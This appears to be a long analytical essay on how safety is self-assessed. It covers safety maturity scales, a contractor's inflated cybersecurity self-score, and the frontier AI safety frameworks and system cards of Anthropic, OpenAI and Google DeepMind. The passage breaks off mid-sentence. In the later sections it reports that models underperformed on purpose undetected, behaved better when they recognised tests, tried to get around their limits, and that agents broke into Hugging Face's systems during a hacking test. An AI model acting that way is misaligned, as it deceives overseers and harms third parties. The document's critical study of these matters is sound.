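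The Parker, Lawrie and Hudson scale has been tested more than most maturity scales. In *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*, Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006) split the descriptions of the five levels into separate statements and used a questionnaire to see whether employees' answers would sort the statements back into five groups. The results partly supported five distinct levels. Employees tended to see the desirable features as belonging together, and likewise the undesirable ones. They may have found it easier to tell good from bad than to tell level 3 from level 4.

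Later papers have sometimes called a maturity model "validated" on little evidence. *A Maturity Model for Resilient Safety Culture Development in Construction Companies* (2022) presents a model with 19 aspects of safety on five levels. It calls the model validated after fifteen experts from the Australian construction industry read it and rated its reliability 4.6 out of 5. But experts can't judge a scale's reliability just by reading it. Two of them would have had to rate the same construction firm separately and compare their answers.

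There is also little evidence that organisations climb the levels as the models imply. The safety researcher Andrew Hale said in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether organisations can move up the scale. Goncalves Filho and Waterson add that safety can get worse quickly, whereas the levels suggest steady progress. They also warn that comparing organisations' results, as in a league table, can lead organisations to game their scores.

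The best argument for maturity models is that the process of scoring may be more useful than the score. Dalmeny got its near-miss system because fitters and managers discussed what was wrong, and the system would have been just as useful if the site had really been at level 2. This argument supports only internal use of a model, because outsiders who see a published score don't get the discussion behind it.

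### The score that MORSECORP filed

Safety culture is vague, so a self-score might be more trustworthy if it counted specific things that a company has or hasn't done. The US Department of Defense has such a score for its contractors' cybersecurity. Contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information must follow NIST SP 800-171, a standard from the National Institute of Standards and Technology with 110 security controls. The controls cover matters such as who can log in and how the company responds to an attack.

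A contractor with every control in place scores 110, and each missing control lowers the score. The lowest possible score is −203, so the 110 controls are worth 313 points in total, or a little under three each on average. Some controls are worth more than others, so a dangerous gap lowers the score more than a trivial one. This deals with part of the problem of the two chemical firms, but the score is still a total, and one serious gap can lower it as much as several small ones.

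MORSECORP is a defence contractor in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Army and Air Force contracts that required all 110 controls. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104. In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was −142. MORSECORP corrected the figure in June 2023, three months after the government served it with a subpoena about its cybersecurity. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had knowingly made false claims for payment. The company admitted these facts, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*.

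The two scores are 246 points apart on a scale of 313. A score of 104 means that a company lacks only a handful of controls. The law firm Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* adds that the consultant found only 22% of the controls in place, which means about 86 of the 110 were missing. The missing controls lowered the score by 252 points, or about 2.9 each, close to the average for all controls. The low score therefore came from the number of missing controls rather than from a few with high point values.

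According to the same law firm, MORSECORP filed its score on 21 January 2021, the same date that ended a three-year period in which it had no consolidated written security plan for each of its systems. It apparently had the written plans by the day it reported a score of 104, but didn't have the controls in place until long afterwards.

The admitted facts don't explain how MORSECORP arrived at its score of 104. The person who filled in the form may have misunderstood the controls, and the two scores are 18 months apart. The delay after July 2022 is harder to excuse, because by then the company had a much lower score from its own consultant but left the old one in the government's system for about eleven months. A whistleblower brought the case to court and received $851,000 of the settlement. In its account of the case, the Department of Justice doesn't mention a routine government check.

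### Why the department wanted outside assessors

The department already had reason to distrust self-reported compliance. In a 2022 audit, the DoD Office of Inspector General found that contracting officers had not verified whether contractors followed the standard. A September 2020 rule required them to do so only for contracts that the department awarded or extended after 30 November 2020. The inspectors warned that weaknesses could go undetected under older contracts.

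The department responded with the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which still lets some contractors assess themselves but requires others to be assessed by an accredited outside organisation. In 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* reported that the programme's first phase required only self-reporting, with outside assessments planned for the second.

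Outside assessors help only if they are competent. In its January 2025 *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations*, the DoD Office of Inspector General warned that without an effective authorisation process, the department couldn't be sure that all assessors were qualified. Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026) summarises the audit as finding that the department had not effectively carried out its own procedures for checking assessors' eligibility.

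### Whether MORSECORP was typical

MORSECORP's gap of 246 points can't be taken as typical. The case became public because a whistleblower sued and the government found the evidence worth pursuing, and both are more likely when the gap is large. A contractor that reported 90 but should have scored 75 would probably never appear in a press release.

MeriTalk (2026) reported on a survey of 302 defence contractors whose average self-score was 51, up from 33 a year earlier. At roughly three points a control, a contractor that gives itself 51 is reporting that about 20 controls are missing. Many contractors evidently file low scores voluntarily, whereas MORSECORP did so only after it came under investigation.

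In the same survey, only 65% of contractors who had submitted a score were extremely or very confident that it was accurate, compared with 89% the year before and 94% in 2024. Contractors may have been inflating their scores and feeling uneasy about it. Or they may have examined their own systems more closely because outside assessments were coming, and found the controls hard to judge. The second explanation would be good news, but we can't tell from the survey which is right, because nobody rescored the contractors independently.

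HCRS, which offers to help contractors comply, gives a much more alarming figure. It cites another firm, FutureFeed, as saying that audits found errors at 75% of contractors that had declared themselves fully compliant. This is a secondhand sales claim, and even if it is correct, a contractor that missed one control would count the same as one that missed 86.

Government auditors have examined contractors' networks directly. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Vulnerable Systems* summarises an Inspector General's audit of nine contractors, in which common lapses included failing to track threats or fix known weaknesses consistently. The sample is small, and the DoD Office of Inspector General has used nonstatistical samples for this work, so its results don't show how common these lapses are across the industry.

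A random sample of contractors, each scored both by itself and by an independent assessor working to the same scope at about the same time, would settle the question. CMMC could eventually supply this data if the department keeps the original self-scores and publishes the differences. The existing evidence is enough to say that a self-score can be badly wrong for years without the customer noticing, but not to say how often this happens.

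### Scales for AI organisations

Microsoft researchers published a maturity model for responsible AI in 2023. That year MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government and had helped to develop the original software framework, published one for organisations adopting AI. Both have five levels and cover the management of AI in general, so a high rating on either would reveal little about whether a developer of the most capable models would withhold a model after a bad test result. The Microsoft researchers drew on interviews and focus groups with practitioners, much as Parker and her colleagues did in the oil industry. This is a sensible way to write descriptors, but it can't show that two assessors would agree on a rating. The proposed AI Assurance Levels rate how much confidence an audit can support rather than how mature the developer is.

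Testing the reliability of a scale for AI developers would be fairly easy if a developer cooperated. Two teams could rate the developer separately, from the same documents and interviews, and publish both sets of ratings area by area. Validity is harder to test, because nobody can compare the ratings with a count of catastrophes. Researchers would have to compare them with failures common enough to count, such as outside testers getting past a model's safeguards. The assessors would also need to finish their ratings before seeing those results, or they would repeat the mistake of the safety scales that use accident rates to choose the level.

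## What AI safety frameworks commit developers to

A maturity model rates an organisation. A safety framework mostly rates a model, and the rating should determine what the company does next.

### The parts of a framework

Most frameworks list risks, set a threshold for each, and specify the safeguards for each threshold, who makes decisions, and how the document can be changed. The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second version. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but no replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. Google DeepMind published the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025.

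The developers' lists of risks overlap a lot. Anthropic's list covers AI that helps people make known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, AI that helps them make new kinds, AI that sabotages the organisations relying on it, and the automation of research, especially research on AI. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's list is similar but also includes models that manipulate people on a large scale.

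It is harder to say where each threshold lies. Some thresholds describe what a person could do with the model. A model reaches Anthropic's first weapons threshold if it can significantly help people with a background such as an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. The threshold for AI research instead describes the effect on the whole field. Anthropic considers this threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its normal rate and automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

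Doubling here means making as much progress in one year as would otherwise take two. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples in a normal year and methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain (3 × 3). Because progress compounds, two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so a year of doubled progress has to bring an 81-fold gain too, not an 18-fold one.

Each threshold comes with safeguards. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain protections, including filters on dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways past the filters, and measures against theft of the model. OpenAI's "Critical" level, which is above its "High" level, requires safeguards during development as well as before release. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, GPT-6 Astra, at the Critical level for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the model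 could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

Under these frameworks, nearly all the decision-makers are inside the company. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the company's directors. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee oversees them. Google DeepMind also leaves the decision to internal bodies.

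Developers can change their frameworks at any time. At Anthropic, the board must approve every change in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record what changed.

The table compares this arrangement with the charters and maturity models of other industries.

| | Voluntary charter | Maturity model | Safety framework |
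|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the criteria | A trade association or a group of companies | Researchers, consultants or a large customer | The developer |
| What the rating covers | The organisation | The organisation | Mainly the model and its safeguards |
| Who scores | Each member, sometimes with an outside auditor | The organisation, a consultant or an accredited assessor | The developer, sometimes with outside testers or reviewers |
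| Who sees the result | Often only the association and other members | Usually the organisation, sometimes a customer | Staff see most of it, and the public sees what the developer publishes |
| What follows from failure | Embarrassment and, in theory, expulsion | Usually a plan to improve, or a lost contract | More safeguards or a delay if the developer so decides, and possibly a fine |

Members of Responsible Care at least scored themselves against a code their association had written, whereas an AI developer writes its own framework and can change a threshold it finds inconvenient. A framework's effect on conduct therefore depends heavily on how exact its promises are and how hard they are to change.

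### Twelve frameworks, 65 criteria

The most detailed study of these commitments comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. For each score, it gives the passage the score is based on, the reasoning and a suggested improvement, so companies can dispute individual scores.

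Anthropic had the highest total, 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%.

The study also gives a "peer ceiling", the total for an imaginary company that matched the best score any of the twelve achieved on each criterion. Suppose the only two criteria were risk officer and internal audit, weighted equally. If one company scored 75% on the first and 0% on the second, and another scored 0% and 50%, their totals would be 37.5% and 25%, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5%, the average of 75% and 50%.

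A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would earn only 54% of the available marks, though that is three times the median. Each of these commitments already appears in at least one company's framework, so competitors can hardly claim that any one of them is impossible. It is less certain that a single company could take on all of them together.

| Area | Peer ceiling | Median | Gap (percentage points) |
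|---|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Risk treatment | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Risk identification | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% | 22 |

The gap is largest in governance, meaning who makes decisions, who checks them and who can object. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, and G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% for internal audit.

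Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance has the highest ceiling because companies can borrow from other industries, while analyzing AI risks may need methods that researchers are still developing. This makes the low median for governance harder to excuse, since companies can take steps such as appointing a risk officer without new research.

Some commitments were weak at every company. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on looking for dangers that nobody had yet listed. On the danger of people losing control of an AI system, companies usually described research they hoped to do rather than describing safeguards.

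The study acknowledges that its scores have limits. They show whether a commitment is in the document, not how good it is or whether the company keeps it. A company that ignores a thorough framework would outscore a careful company with a short one. Scoring also involves judgement, so, as with maturity models, it would help to know whether a second team would reach the same scores. The criteria come from an earlier paper led by Siméon Campos, who also co-wrote the study, so SaferAI measured companies against a standard it had helped write. Anthropic has since rewritten its framework, so its 34% applies to an older version.

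### How wording keeps the decision open

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for their most significant actions, including a pause in development. A company that promises only to consider a pause can keep that promise by discussing one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses similar wording. It requires a safety review at each stage of a model's life, but the determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group.

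Words such as "severe" and "acceptable" also leave companies discretion, because they often aren't tied to a measurable condition. OpenAI does better than most by defining severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But a limit on risk also needs a probability, and OpenAI promises only to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post, objects that the sections on safeguards mostly don't state how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

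Anthropic now defines catastrophic risk less exactly than it did in 2023, when it used figures much like OpenAI's. Version 3.4 of its framework uses the term in its "plain meaning", gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples, and leaves numerical definitions to the separate documents Anthropic writes to comply with the law.

In version 3.4 of its safety framework, Anthropic commits to a specific schedule: "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." The wording is precise enough that anyone can use the reports' publication dates to check whether Anthropic has kept the commitment.

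Anthropic makes a loose commitment to match competitors' better safeguards. If it has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard is significantly better than its own, and could copy it at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match the competitor's standard, but it "will not necessarily delay" development or release. It is hard to think of conduct that would clearly break this promise, other than making no effort at all. To show a breach, an outsider would have to know how strong Anthropic's evidence was, how much the safeguard would have cost and how hard the company had tried.

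The company commits to strict terms on what it publishes but only loose terms on what it builds. The Responsible Care codes had a similar weakness, since they set no targets for pollution.

Anthropic sets itself some exact goals beyond publication in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. One was to find ways past its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it would compare the two sets of findings in a report. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists the goal as completed on 6 October 2026. The goal is more specific than almost anything in the policy itself, but the company describes its roadmap goals as public goals that it will grade itself on, and "not hard commitments".

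Vague wording could also make frameworks harder to enforce legally. Stelling and colleagues note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is still unclear what counts as a violation.

### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This promise was the part of the policy most likely to cost Anthropic money. In May 2025, Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

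Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. It separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now industry recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

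Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does, so if one company pauses development to improve its safeguards while the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development. The company that paused also loses its ability to study the most advanced models and to influence the rest of the industry. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

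The argument has some force, because a pause by one of several equal competitors might reduce the total danger very little. But the same argument applies to almost any costly precaution in a competitive industry, and every company can use it at once. If each developer's caution depends on what the others do, they can all keep developing without breaking a promise.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. It will then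 delay as needed to match them.

Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them has weak safeguards. Anthropic gives this situation as its reason for changing the policy, and it may well be the most dangerous one. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

The new version added disclosure requirements. If Anthropic considers the industry's risk high and goes ahead partly because competitors would do the same, it must publish that reasoning, describe what it has done to alert the public, and obtain explicit approval from the board and the trust when the argument about competitors plays a major role. Anthropic also promises to say when its own models pose significant risks in absolute terms. The policy now requires more openness from Anthropic but less restraint. Readers might learn much more about a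 dangerous decision, but Anthropic could still make the same one.

The threshold in those two promises began to matter in practice in November 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research based on expected progress, although it did not think its newest released model had met it. The promise to delay still depends on what Anthropic knows about its competitors.

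According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to work on its safeguards. It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on future models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said no safety incident had prompted the postponement.

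These steps show that a company can be more careful than its policy requires. Anthropic (2026) had noted in April, in the policy's list of changes, that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But nobody could have predicted a six-week delay from reading the policy, and Anthropic could resume its earlier pace without breaking a promise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", argues for slowing down instead, and hopes to formalise the voluntary steps over time. Anthropic plans a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). If that policy includes thresholds and dates, it could restore part of what version 3.0 removed.

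Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, included the loss of the unilateral promise in a list of complaints about Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), sets out the list and the reply from Amodei, who pointed to costly choices such as aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying a model called Mythos. That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's conduct, but it doesn't replace a promise that others can hold the company to. In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement accusing Anthropic of taking severe risks and watering down its commitments. The Center for AI Safety organised the statement and described it in its newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

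### OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made similar changes

Google DeepMind and OpenAI tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour before Anthropic did. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

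Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards fall across the industry. If company A relaxes a filter because company B has released a model without one, company C can then cite both. Each can truthfully say that it added little to an existing danger, even if the three together have added a lot. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the competitor would slow this process but not stop it, because a safeguard can be stronger than a very weak one and still be weak.

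OpenAI's April 2025 revision also removed persuasion as a risk category. Under the first version of its framework, a model would reach the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing, and agreed only that society has to deal with some aspects of persuasion. By contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework five months later.

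OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised a sharper focus and stronger requirements for reducing risk. The critical post that doubted the strength of the commitment also described the new structure as more sensible, and much better at addressing the danger that a misaligned model causes harm while in use inside the company. The revision was therefore not a retreat in every respect, even if it weakened some promises.

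Readers also need to check which document contains a promise. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and still contains the practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic has a similar division, and Calvin complained that its legal document has no binding provisions on internal use of its models.

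### The case for publishing early and revising

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defends publishing imperfect policies early and revising them. If companies wait until researchers know how to measure these dangers, they may already have built the dangerous models. An early policy gives staff something to work towards and critics something specific to attack.

Anthropic's experience supports part of this case. Its first policy required a round of tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule led staff to test often when they should have been improving the tests, and it extended the interval to six months in October 2024. The policy also set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, but Anthropic later concluded that this ability, at the level it had first chosen, did not justify the stronger safeguards. It would have been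 difficult to know either of these things in 2023 without trying the policy.

A company can describe a convenient change to its safety framework as a lesson. Anthropic extended the interval between tests after completing one round three days late, a lapse it disclosed itself. In May 2025 it narrowed its next set of security protections so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated employees from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that misuse by large numbers of outsiders was the greater worry. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under those protections. The reasoning may be sound, but a company about to face a requirement has a strong incentive to decide it is unnecessary.

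Readers can judge such cases only if companies publish what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders cannot easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat. The finding does not refute Karnofsky's argument, but it shows that companies should have the freedom to experiment only if they explain their revisions, since otherwise outsiders don't learn the results.

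Anthropic meets this condition better than most. Its log gives reasons for nearly every version, and it has published marked-up copies of several. But its reason for dropping the promise to pause differs in kind from its reasons for changing a test schedule. Anthropic dropped the promise because it revised its view of how competitors would behave, not because it had tried pausing and found it harmful. Anyone could have foreseen in 2023 that competitors might not stop.

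Karnofsky answers that the promise was never as firm as people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, he points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had stated in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily think the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". If he is right, version 3.0 broke no promise and made the document more honest. But it also means that for more than two years many readers credited Anthropic with a commitment that it had reserved the right to withdraw just when keeping it would have been hardest.

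Revision looks better in the case of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, which the company declared met in November 2026 after narrowing the definition twice. In April it clarified that AI must double the rate of progress, not just the productivity of researchers. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI were merely offsetting a slowdown from other causes. Making the threshold harder to reach looks suspicious in a company that was approaching it, but the changes did not keep Anthropic from declaring it met.

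## How a developer judges its own model

Before Anthropic could declare its research threshold met, people in the company had to decide what would count as evidence and whether they had enough. Developers make the same kind of judgement in a series of steps before each major release. They have some discretion at every step, and outsiders can follow some steps much better than others.

| Step | What the company decides | What a reader of the system card can usually see |
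|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Which routes to harm to consider | A description of each route |
| Choice of test | Which tasks stand in for the danger | The tests it used, but not those it rejected |
| Drawing out ability | How much time, equipment and expert help to give the model | Part of the set-up |
| Result | Which version of the model to test and how to score it | Scores, often without the questions |
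| Comparison with the threshold | Whether the results amount to crossing it | The conclusion and some of the reasons |
| Safeguards | How much protection is enough | The types of safeguard and some test results |
| Internal review | Who examines the case and what they receive | That a review process exists |
| Executive decision | Whether to release, restrict or delay | The decision |

### One danger, step by step

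A threat model is an account of how a model could cause harm, for example by helping someone develop a new kind of biological weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, Anthropic treats rare expert talent as the limiting factor. Its threshold for novel weapons, called CB-2, therefore depends on whether the model could functionally replace such experts. A company that thought laboratory skill was the main obstacle would set a different threshold and might reach a different verdict on the same model.

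Nobody can test the danger directly, so the company chooses tasks that resemble parts of it. For CB-2, Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 design RNA sequences and predict which altered versions of a virus's shell would still package genetic material. A reader needs specialist knowledge to judge how closely either task resembles making a weapon.

A low score means little unless the testers tried hard to get a high one. Models refuse many dangerous requests, so Anthropic also tests a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Better software tools, more attempts and more expert guidance can all raise a score, and the company decides when to stop trying. The model might also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model could do this undetected when OpenAI pushed it to. Even without being pushed, a model that recognises a test may hide an ability or behave better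 than it would in real use, so a reassuring result is less informative.

The scores can be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health questions nearly three weeks after release because it had misconfigured the test. A more common problem is saturation, where models do so well on a test that it no longer measures how capable they are. The developer then has to compare the model with the threshold largely by judgement.

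Safeguards can lead a company to a reassuring conclusion about a product even if the underlying model did badly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, without the extra protections Anthropic applies in normal use, the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in one set of tests. The case for releasing it therefore depends partly on filters and monitoring outside the model.

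The last two steps are the hardest to see from outside. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and the Anthropic staff who draft risk reports can only make recommendations to executives, so the people responsible for commercial results also make the final decision about risk. Outsiders would learn that executives had overruled a reviewer only if someone disclosed both the recommendation and the decision.

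OpenAI added a stricter, earlier check after its agents, while taking a hacking test in July 2026, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alignment tests can now block a new Astra model from internal use, and they are followed by a period of restricted use before most staff get access. Someone at OpenAI still sets the pass mark, but a failed test stops the model by default, whereas an advisory group has to persuade an executive to stop it.

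### Lacking an ability, possibly having it, and acting as if it does

To show that a model lacks an ability, testers need to give it a task that requires the ability, try seriously to get it to succeed, and see it clearly fail. Anthropic claims that Opus 5.5 lacks an ability when it writes that the model remains far from substituting for the company's researchers.

Failing to rule out an ability is a weaker finding than showing that the model has it. The model has no clear failures on the tests, but the tests don't establish what it could do in the real world. For example, a model might solve every exercise in a hacking course and still fail against a well-defended bank.

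A company can also apply safeguards without determining whether its model has reached the threshold for them. Anthropic applied a stricter standard in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 to avoid difficult and subjective assessments of this kind. This protects the public if the model is more capable than it looked, but it also gives the company less reason to find out, since the answer would no longer change the safeguards.

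Calling a worrying test result "inconclusive" sounds like a reason to wait for a better test, even when the company could also say that it "cannot rule out" the ability, which sounds like a reason to act. A version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training scored within the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. Those are fair objections, but a flawed test doesn't rule the ability out either. In August, OpenAI had imposed stricter controls on the grounds that it could not rule out a hacking ability, though it may have had stronger evidence.

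### Claude Opus 5.5

In the Opus 5.5 card, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities, meaning it crosses the company's threshold for help with known weapons. As a result, the company gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

The judgement that Opus 5.5 falls short of CB-2 is harder to assess. It relies on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, in which Anthropic found that the two models differed only modestly across its tests and that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several weaknesses it had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. The test results and observed weaknesses are evidence, but calling those weaknesses disqualifying is a judgement. A reader could accept every score and still think that a skilled team could work around the weaknesses.

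Anthropic was uncertain about its earlier verdicts. In June it called its CB-2 finding for Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. It held the finding for Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The summary of the Opus 5.5 card has no such qualification, although the model's rating depends on the previous one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel weapons, so the June and September judgements may rest on different wordings of the threshold.

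Comparing each model only with the previous one can hide a gradual rise. Suppose the threshold is 12 points above the first model's score and each new model gains 5 points. Each gain is modest, but the third successor scores 15 points above the first model and so exceeds the threshold. Anthropic can catch this only if it also keeps comparing its models with the threshold. It did explain why Opus 5.5 could not substitute for scarce experts, which is better than relying only on the model's resemblance to the previous one.

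Anthropic concluded from its own measurements that there had been no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in its research. This requires judgement, because the company has to decide how long an acceleration must last to be sustained, and how much of it to attribute to AI instead of, say, more staff or computing power. Such a test can also only detect a doubling late, because the doubling has to continue for some time before it counts as sustained. Two months later Anthropic declared the threshold met on the basis of expected progress. It described outside testing as consistent with its September finding, although METR, which did some of that testing, had not set out to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

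Critics had already objected to this part of the assessment. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi complained that the tests of autonomy were fully saturated and that Anthropic was "going on vibes". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is, likewise found that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests had saturated. Expert judgement may be the best method left once the tests have saturated, but it would be easier to trust if the company wrote down beforehand what evidence would change its experts' minds.

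Anthropic also uses its own models to judge how much research they do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. It noted that its own models had made the ratings. A model might give Claude too much credit, or miss a decision that researchers made in conversation and never wrote down. Staff could check for this by rating a random sample of the same work without seeing the model's answers. The problem isn't limited to this figure. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi had complained that most of that model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude.

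Misalignment is the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, rated this risk "very low". Anthropic raised the rating in its August risk report and explained the change in the card for Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The later Opus 5.5 card states that the risk "remains" low, which could lead a reader to think the rating had not changed.

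Anthropic raised the rating citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations, not poor test results for Opus 5.5. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as writing that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". In this case Anthropic let its judgement override the formal argument and chose the more cautious rating, the opposite of what a critic of self-assessment would expect.

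That argument is a chain of claims, most of which estimate likelihood in words. Anthropic argues, for example, that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. Without numbers, readers can't combine these estimates or tell how far apart "low" and "very low" are. The risk can also change while its label stays the same. In an earlier report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", so it had already risen once under the same label.

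*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that when Anthropic published the August rating, it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5 and AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. A company can't wait for every investigation to finish before it reports, but this one bore directly on the question the report was meant to answer.

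Opus 5.5 then did well on Anthropic's alignment tests. It had the best score yet on the company's automated audit, which puts models through thousands of simulated situations. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that in another test it tried to get around its limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still kept the rating at "low" in September, the level it had raised it to in August because of real incidents. The company had broadened its tests to include impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents, but Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the testing "still has limits". Keeping it there seems right, since the incidents had shown that models could misbehave in ways the earlier tests had not led Anthropic to expect.

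### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's judgement of Astra took a different course, from uncertainty to a positive finding in less than four weeks. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

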